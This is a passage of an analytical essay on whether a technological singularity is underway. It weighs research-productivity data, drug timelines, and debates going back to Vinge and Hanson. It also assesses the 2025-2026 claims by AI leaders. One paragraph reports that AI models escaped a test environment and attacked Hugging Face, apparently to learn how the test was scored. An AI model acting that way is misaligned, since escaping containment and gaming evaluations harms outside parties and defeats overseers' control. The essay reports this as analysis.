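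*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect that Hanson had described. Keeping up the regular doubling of chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. The paper also found that in other industries, research effort kept rising while each researcher contributed less. It calculated that research effort across the American economy has to double every 13 years just to keep income per person growing steadily. The blog Nintil points to a follow-up that found a similar decline in research productivity outside the United States.

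But increasing difficulty doesn't necessarily stop a feedback loop. In an early essay, which he later called an illustration and not a forecast, Yudkowsky imagined researchers who run on computer chips and need two years of their own time to double the chips' speed. After the first doubling, they think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on, until they reach infinite speed after four years. Hanson objected that real chip research hadn't sped up this way as more people joined it.

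The figure from Bloom and colleagues lets us correct the example. The effort needed rose 18-fold over about 43 years, so it doubled roughly every ten years. Chip density doubled about five times per decade over that period, so each doubling took about 15% more work than the one before. The last column below also adds six months for building and testing each generation of chips, a delay that faster thinking doesn't shorten.

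| Doubling of speed | Work never gets harder | 15% more work each time | 15% more work, plus building time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 years | 2 years | 2.5 years |
| Second | 1 year | 1.15 years | 1.65 years |
| Third | 0.5 years | 0.66 years | 1.16 years |
| Fifth | 0.13 years | 0.22 years | 0.72 years |
| Infinite speed after | 4 years | 4.7 years | Never |

The increasing difficulty delays the runaway by only about eight months, but the building time prevents it. Speed still eventually doubles about every six months, five times faster than at the start. Chips are an unusually favourable case, because in fields such as farming and medicine, difficulty has risen much faster relative to progress. Better crops also don't make anyone think faster, so farming has no feedback loop to offset the rising difficulty.

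Newer work disputes that the slowdown comes from a shortage of ideas. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, studied four decades of American firms and found that they now get more patents for each unit of research effort. The link between a firm's patents and its growth has also held fairly steady, but the growth that patents don't account for has declined. Patents are an imperfect measure, since firms may have begun to patent smaller ideas, although an earlier version of the paper found little sign of a general decline in high-quality patents. The chip figure still stands because it doesn't depend on patents.

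*AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the American think tank EIG, points out that if Bloom and colleagues are right, a huge number of AI researchers is just what growth needs. If Fort and colleagues are right, they might produce plenty of ideas but have a disappointing effect on the economy. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas have become harder to sell. That would support More, who expected a superintelligence to spend much of its time dealing with slower organisations.

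### Proofs and patients

Of all fields, mathematics comes closest to requiring only thought. A proof needs no laboratory, and a computer can check it line by line if someone writes it in a suitable formal language. AI systems solved several open mathematical problems in late 2026 without anyone having to build anything or wait for anything to grow.

Drug development is very different. Insilico Medicine used AI to find a protein to target and propose molecules for rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. The company had chosen its candidate by early 2021, after about 18 months, whereas companies often take three or four years to reach that stage. Safety studies and trials in healthy volunteers followed. The first results from patients appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025, about six years after the project began. In that trial, 71 people took the drug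 or a placebo for 12 weeks. On average, those taking 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out 98 millilitres more than before, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less.

The result is promising, but the trial was small and mainly tested safety. Larger trials for this disease usually follow patients for a year. If AI had done the first 18 months of work instantly, the results would have come after four and a half years instead of six, about 1.3 times as fast.

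Biology explains only part of that wait. Each patient took the drug for 12 weeks, but the trial lasted more than a year because hospitals had to find suitable patients and enrol them. People can remove much of this kind of waiting, as they did with Covid vaccines. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine in two days in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it 11 months later, whereas earlier vaccines had usually taken many years. The company and the government saved time without needing to think faster, by paying for several stages at once and starting to manufacture before they knew whether the vaccine worked.

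Faster thinking speeds up AI research more than medicine but less than mathematics. AI experiments run entirely on computers, which may help explain why AI already leads about a quarter of that work at Anthropic, but a large training run still takes months.

### What would change the estimate

On this evidence, faster thinking alone could transform mathematics and much of software, but it would probably make experimental work only a few times faster. The estimate for experimental work should rise if regulators begin to accept simulated patients in place of some real ones, or if robot laboratories begin to complete rounds of experiments in days instead of months. It should fall if AI does most of the thinking in drug research for a decade and new medicines still arrive at the old rate.

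The most informative number to watch may be the share of drugs entering human trials that reach patients, which is now about one in ten. If AI chose drugs well enough to raise that share to half, the same number of trials would produce five times as many medicines, even if each trial took as long as it does now.

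## Could people living through a singularity tell?

If faster thinking transforms mathematics long before it transforms medicine, some people could live through a singularity while their neighbours noticed little. Vinge, Kurzweil and Kelly disagree about whether anyone could be sure it had begun.

Vinge thought the change would probably come faster than any earlier technical revolution. It might seem "as if our artifacts as a whole had suddenly wakened", and people would not be able to understand the era that followed. Kurzweil expects change to follow a smooth curve, with effects nobody could miss. In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) says Kurzweil predicts an "unmistakable break". This slightly overstates his view, because he thinks only people who haven't merged with their machines would experience a break. Kelly expects a real shift that people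 recognise only afterwards, because they would be inside the new order as a neuron is inside a mind.

If a singularity of Vinge's kind came suddenly, people could hardly dispute that it had started. He also allowed for a soft takeoff, during which people could disagree about whether it was happening. But when he listed the possible outcomes in September 1998, he grouped a singularity that "is not recognizable" with one that never happens.

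### Goldfish, insects and superhumans

Most people who doubted Vinge's idea doubted that machines could ever match humans. The commentators Hanson gathered in 1998 mostly accepted that machines could, but objected to Vinge's claim that people couldn't understand what came next. Vinge had compared people facing superhumans to goldfish facing people.

Hanson replied that goldfish fail to understand us because they seem unable to think abstractly. In theories of language, logic and computation, there is a sharp line between narrow systems and general ones, which can express almost any claim and eventually work out a huge range of results. Humans are general in this sense, so a greater mind should be able to explain itself to us. Hanson saw the usual "fog of possibilities" in the future rather than a wall. He also complained that many clever people had stopped thinking past a certain date because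 what lay beyond it was called "unknowable".

Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's point, but he restated it with the qualification that people might understand a higher mind "though perhaps slowly". The qualification matters because someone who read a page a minute for eight hours every day would need 57 years to finish a ten-million-page plan. A group could divide up the reading, or the greater mind could write a summary, but then people would have to trust the summary.

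Hal Finney asked how much understanding people would need. He wrote that insects probably don't understand anything, but their behaviour contains a rough model of the world that works quite well for dealing with humans. Butterflies avoid large animals that might catch them, and lice and cockroaches have thrived by living with us. People might similarly be able to predict the few things about superhumans that matter to people. Finney made this sound more comforting than it is, because an insect's model of the world doesn't help it anticipate insecticide.

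The physicist Michael Nielsen approached the problem by asking what no mind can do. Special relativity implies that anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past, which is a good reason to think that even a superintelligence couldn't do it. In 1982 physicists proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts known since the 1920s. People can therefore discover new limits on future technology without knowing what the technology will be. Computer science also provides limits. For example, no ordinary computer can efficiently solve the general case of Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of finding the output of an enormous circuit from a compact description of it.

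Nielsen also pointed out that prediction doesn't require certainty. Nobody knew that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole in 1996, but the odds strongly favored him. Nielsen conceded that the physical limits he had cited were "arguably not so interesting" and wasn't sure that anyone could say much about politics or society after a singularity, which most people would want to know about.

Bostrom tried to predict what would happen after a singularity from the goals of whatever was in charge. He argued that a superintelligence would have the power to make the world fit its values, and that people would have some influence over those values because they would build it. He thought it would keep its basic values, since rebelling against one's maker is at most a feature of human psychology. There might be only a few plausible sets of values, each putting history on a "track" to a different end state.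 He also predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space in a growing sphere, at a large fraction of the speed of light.

He saw some of the difficulties himself. The builders might make a serious mistake about the values, and even if they didn't, it might be hard to calculate, for example, what arrangement of matter would contain the most pleasure, or to imagine living there. The first difficulty looks worse now than it did in 1998. In 2025, Altman, who runs one of the companies trying to build superintelligence, listed reliable control over the goals AI systems learn as an unsolved problem. Builders who can't be sure of a machine's goals can't use them to forecast much.

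Both sides can be partly right, because people can foresee an outcome without foreseeing the steps that lead to it. A beginner playing a strong chess program can be nearly certain of losing and still be unable to predict its next move.

Vinge partly conceded. After consideration, he claimed that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He called this the mild form of the claim and thought it very credible, though his intuition still favoured the strong form. He had also begun to take seriously a kind of superhuman that people could imagine fairly well. Its conscious part might be no deeper than a person's, but a vast society of unconscious processes would feed it suggestions, giving it extraordinarily good intuition. On the mailing list, Damien Sullivan remarked that a company already works rather like this, since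 its chief executive is only human but makes decisions based on far more processing than one person could do. By that standard, he wrote, the singularity had already happened or was under way.

The claim that the new era would be less understandable is easier to defend than the claim that it would be unknowable, which a single good prediction would disprove. But the milder claim is harder to test, because understanding is a matter of degree and most people already can't explain how their phones work.

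### The same speed-up from two places

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI theorist Marcus Hutter asked who would see a singularity. He imagined a society of minds running on ever faster computers and compared how it would look from outside and from inside.

At first, outsiders could record the fast society and study the recordings in slow motion. But they would keep falling further behind, and eventually their instruments would be too slow to record the details. By then they might see only matter turning into computers and take it for a physical process with no intelligence behind it.

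If a simulated world speeds up along with everyone in it, little need change for the insiders, because their clocks, conversations and careers all keep the same proportions. They could tell only by observing the world outside. At 1,000 times human speed, they would experience nearly three years between one sunrise and the next. Hutter thought that outsiders would be unable to witness a true explosion of intelligence, and that insiders might experience only ordinary progress.

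His insiders are a special case because their world speeds up with them. People in 2026 share the ordinary world with AI systems that work faster than they do, so they are outsiders at an early stage. Staff at Anthropic, for example, can still read what their AI agents write, but they already have trouble keeping up.

The short post *The event horizon is near* makes a similar comparison with a black hole. A distant observer puts the horizon at a fixed place, while someone falling in always sees it further down. This fits what Hutter's insiders would see, and Lorrey's idea of a horizon that retreats as people get cleverer. It doesn't fit what outsiders would see, because a clock falling towards a black hole seems from far away to run slower and slower, whereas fast minds would seem to speed up.

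### The announcements of 2025 and 2026

Several people who build or sell AI now say the singularity has begun. Such talk isn't new, as the title of Axios' *The singularity is here, again* (2023) suggests, but the recent statements are more definite and come from more senior people.

In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He expected the experience to be "impressive but manageable", because people soon get used to each new wonder and ask for the next. As evidence of a feedback loop, he said AI was helping researchers build better AI, which he called a "larval version of recursive self-improvement".

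Altman defines the singularity mainly by its curve, as Kurzweil does. He wrote that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". Kelly used almost the same fact to argue that the singularity is an illusion. Kelly's charts stop at the present, so the steep part is now, while Altman's continue into the future, so the steep part lies ahead. If every point on the curve looks alike, the curve gives no reason to say that the takeoff started in 2025 rather than 1995. Altman needs something else to mark the start, and he offers only the larval feedback loop.

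The event horizon is an odd metaphor for his view, since he went on to make forecasts, including that 2026 would probably bring AI systems that could "figure out novel insights". By August 2026 OpenAI said that its Astra model had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). The forecast was right, which is evidence that he was not past a prediction horizon when he made it.

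In July 2026 Altman told the *Relentless* podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity", and added, "This is the moment." He still described one exponential with no decisive tipping point, so it is unclear what he meant by "the moment". Among journalists, Quiroz-Gutierrez took "singularity" to mean AI that surpasses humans, and a day later Zahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, took it to mean AI that can improve itself. Altman has a financial interest in either reading, because OpenAI sells AI and needs investors to pay for more computers.

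His remark also came just after OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would require AI to escape control, set its own goals and sustain itself. He thought only the escape had happened, because people had set the models' task and OpenAI could still shut them down. METR found in August that hundreds of agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. Nobody had asked them to do that, but the motive still came from the test. The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) reports a similar view from its experts, who said AI could not yet learn as it goes along or make itself smarter.

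Elon Musk had been saying the same as Altman since January. In late July he justified it by saying that AI "is already superhuman at many things". This is closer to Vinge's definition, but being superhuman at many things is a lower bar than being more intelligent than humans overall. Chess programs have been superhuman at chess for decades. Musk also runs an AI company, so he benefits from the same excitement as Altman.

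Patrick and John Collison, the brothers who founded the payments company Stripe, gave the singularity an exact start date. Patrick recalls in Stripe's *A conversation with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman* that he opened the company's conference in late April by declaring it "day 119 of the singularity", which makes 1 January 2026 the first day. An August letter to investors repeated the date. In a passage quoted by TechSpot, the letter concedes that the term is "fuzzy and perhaps already overworked". It says simply that "we decided" on January. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) explains that Stripe means a major inflection point in long-term trends. In Sandberg's list, the inflection point is where growth stops accelerating, so Stripe uses the term for nearly the opposite event.

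Eight months is also very little time to identify a turn in a long-term trend. Stripe has reasons to see one, since 88% of the companies on the Forbes list of leading AI start-ups build on its platform. It also told investors that staying private was the best structure for such a moment.

The two guests at Stripe's conference, who both work for Meta, were less sure what they were living through. Friedman called it "the slow part of the singularity", because the people who improve AI models still have to hold meetings and sleep. Gross said "we don't really know what a singularity is" and that he couldn't tell whether this one would raise or lower prices. He also said large businesses had begun to limit their use of AI over safety worries, and proposed this as a different sign that the singularity had started in early 2026.

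Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the most careful case that the singularity had begun, in a speech to the annual meeting of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in Bangkok in October 2026 (Clark 2026, *Import AI 477*). He defines the singularity as AI speeding up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up, and says that convincing evidence of this appeared in 2026. His examples include AI's part in solving famous mathematical problems, viruses that researchers designed with AI, and AI systems that operate laboratory equipment.

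Clark quotes Vinge in support, but the passage is about what happens "when greater-than-human intelligence drives progress". Clark's examples show AI contributing to progress, sometimes without help, but they don't show a greater-than-human intelligence driving it. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) also defines the singularity by change that people can't keep up with, so this looser meaning may be becoming the more common one.

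Clark's lecture was called "Inside the Event Horizon", yet he too offered a forecast. *Anthropic联合创始人：AI有望令美国GDP提升近50% 但恐超出人类掌控* (2026), a report by the Chinese news agency 财联社, says Anthropic's internal model projects that AI would, under certain conditions, raise American output by nearly half by 2030, from just over $30 trillion to $44 trillion. Clark also said that AI remained under human control and that only a few years remained to build safeguards.

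Clark's company was preparing to go public at the time, and 江流川 reports that Forbes had put his fortune at $15.5 billion. Clark acknowledged that he was both narrating events and helping to cause them. He also asked for unusually strict international rules, which someone who only wanted a higher share price would be unlikely to do.

Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, which is competing to build AGI, says people are "standing in the foothills of the singularity". He doesn't define the term there, but he seems to place the main event in the future. Dario Amodei, Clark's colleague, avoids the word "singularity" and prefers "the AI exponential".

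Most of these speakers put the beginning in 2025 or 2026, but they mean different things by it. Altman means a curve, Musk superhuman skill, the Collisons a change in trends, and Clark a pace that people can't match. Their similar dates therefore don't confirm one another. The speakers' financial interests don't make them wrong, but they do make it more important that somebody else can check the claims.

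### What this does to Kelly's claim

If no great transition is under way, the announcements are false alarms and don't test Kelly's claim. If one is, some people have noticed it while it is happening, and Kelly was wrong that a singularity is visible only in retrospect.

Kelly could reply that people who notice faster models and solved problems have noticed the wrong thing. Those changes would be like extra neurons, and the new form of organisation might be something nobody is discussing. That is possible, but his comparison has the same weakness that Hanson found in the goldfish comparison. A neuron can't see the mind it belongs to because it can't think, whereas people can study systems they are part of, as economists do. People have also had a word for this transition, "singularity", since 1958.

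An early announcement of a singularity also doesn't prove that anyone could tell, because with enough announcements, one will eventually be right by luck. One such announcement came at an AI conference in 1982, when an audience member told Vinge that people and their technology had merged into a single organism centuries ago. To count as recognising a singularity, people would have to say beforehand what they were looking for and then find it.

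Recessions, too, can be hard to confirm while they are happening. The committee that dates American recessions announced in December 2008 that one had begun in December 2007. During that year, people who said the country was in recession had good evidence and were right, but they couldn't yet settle the argument. A weaker version of Kelly's claim, that people can suspect a singularity while living through it but may confirm it only later, fits the present argument well and is also true of most large historical changes.

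### What would count as evidence

In 1998, Vinge suggested some signs to watch for. One was that the most effective research organisations would stop running short of scientists and engineers. Another was lasting unemployment caused by technology, rather than jobs moving between industries. Neither has clearly appeared. AI now does a good deal of research work, but people still direct it. Clark told the IMF that AI was destroying jobs in call centres and creating them in research.

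Economic growth offers a clearer test. Anthropic's conditional forecast works out to about 10% a year for four years. That would be extremely fast for a rich country, and Clark admitted that it sounded crazy. But Nordhaus's definition requires 20%, so the future Clark described would not count as a singularity by 2030.

For each version of the singularity, the table gives one observation that would persuade a reasonable sceptic. Some of these are stricter tests than supporters of that version would require.

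| Version | What would count | Seen by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Greater-than-human minds (Vinge) | One system outdoes the best people at nearly every intellectual task | No, though AI is superhuman at many separate tasks |
| An era people can't understand (Vinge) | Experts can't follow major advances, even with time and explanations | No clear case |
| Intelligence explosion (Good, Chalmers) | AI builds several better successors in a row without people, and the gains don't shrink | No, AI does part of the work under human direction |
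| Intelligence amplification | Enhanced people out-think the best unenhanced ones and design better enhancements | No |
| Self-copying factories (Drexler, Hall) | A factory builds a complete working copy of itself, and so does the copy | No |
| A network that wakes up | A network keeps pursuing a goal that no person or single program gave it | Not established |
| Uploading (Hanson) | An emulated person recalls private memories and does the original's job | No |
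| Kurzweil's threshold | A year's new computers equal a billion times all human brainpower | No |
| Progress too fast to follow (Clark) | Specialists who use AI still can't keep up with their own fields | Disputed, and nobody has agreed on a measure |
| Economic singularity (Nordhaus) | Growth stays above 20% a year | No |
| A turn in long-term trends (Stripe) | Several years of data show a lasting break from the old trends | Too early to say |
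| Phase transition (Kelly) | People look back and agree that the rules changed | Not possible yet, and Kelly gives no earlier test |
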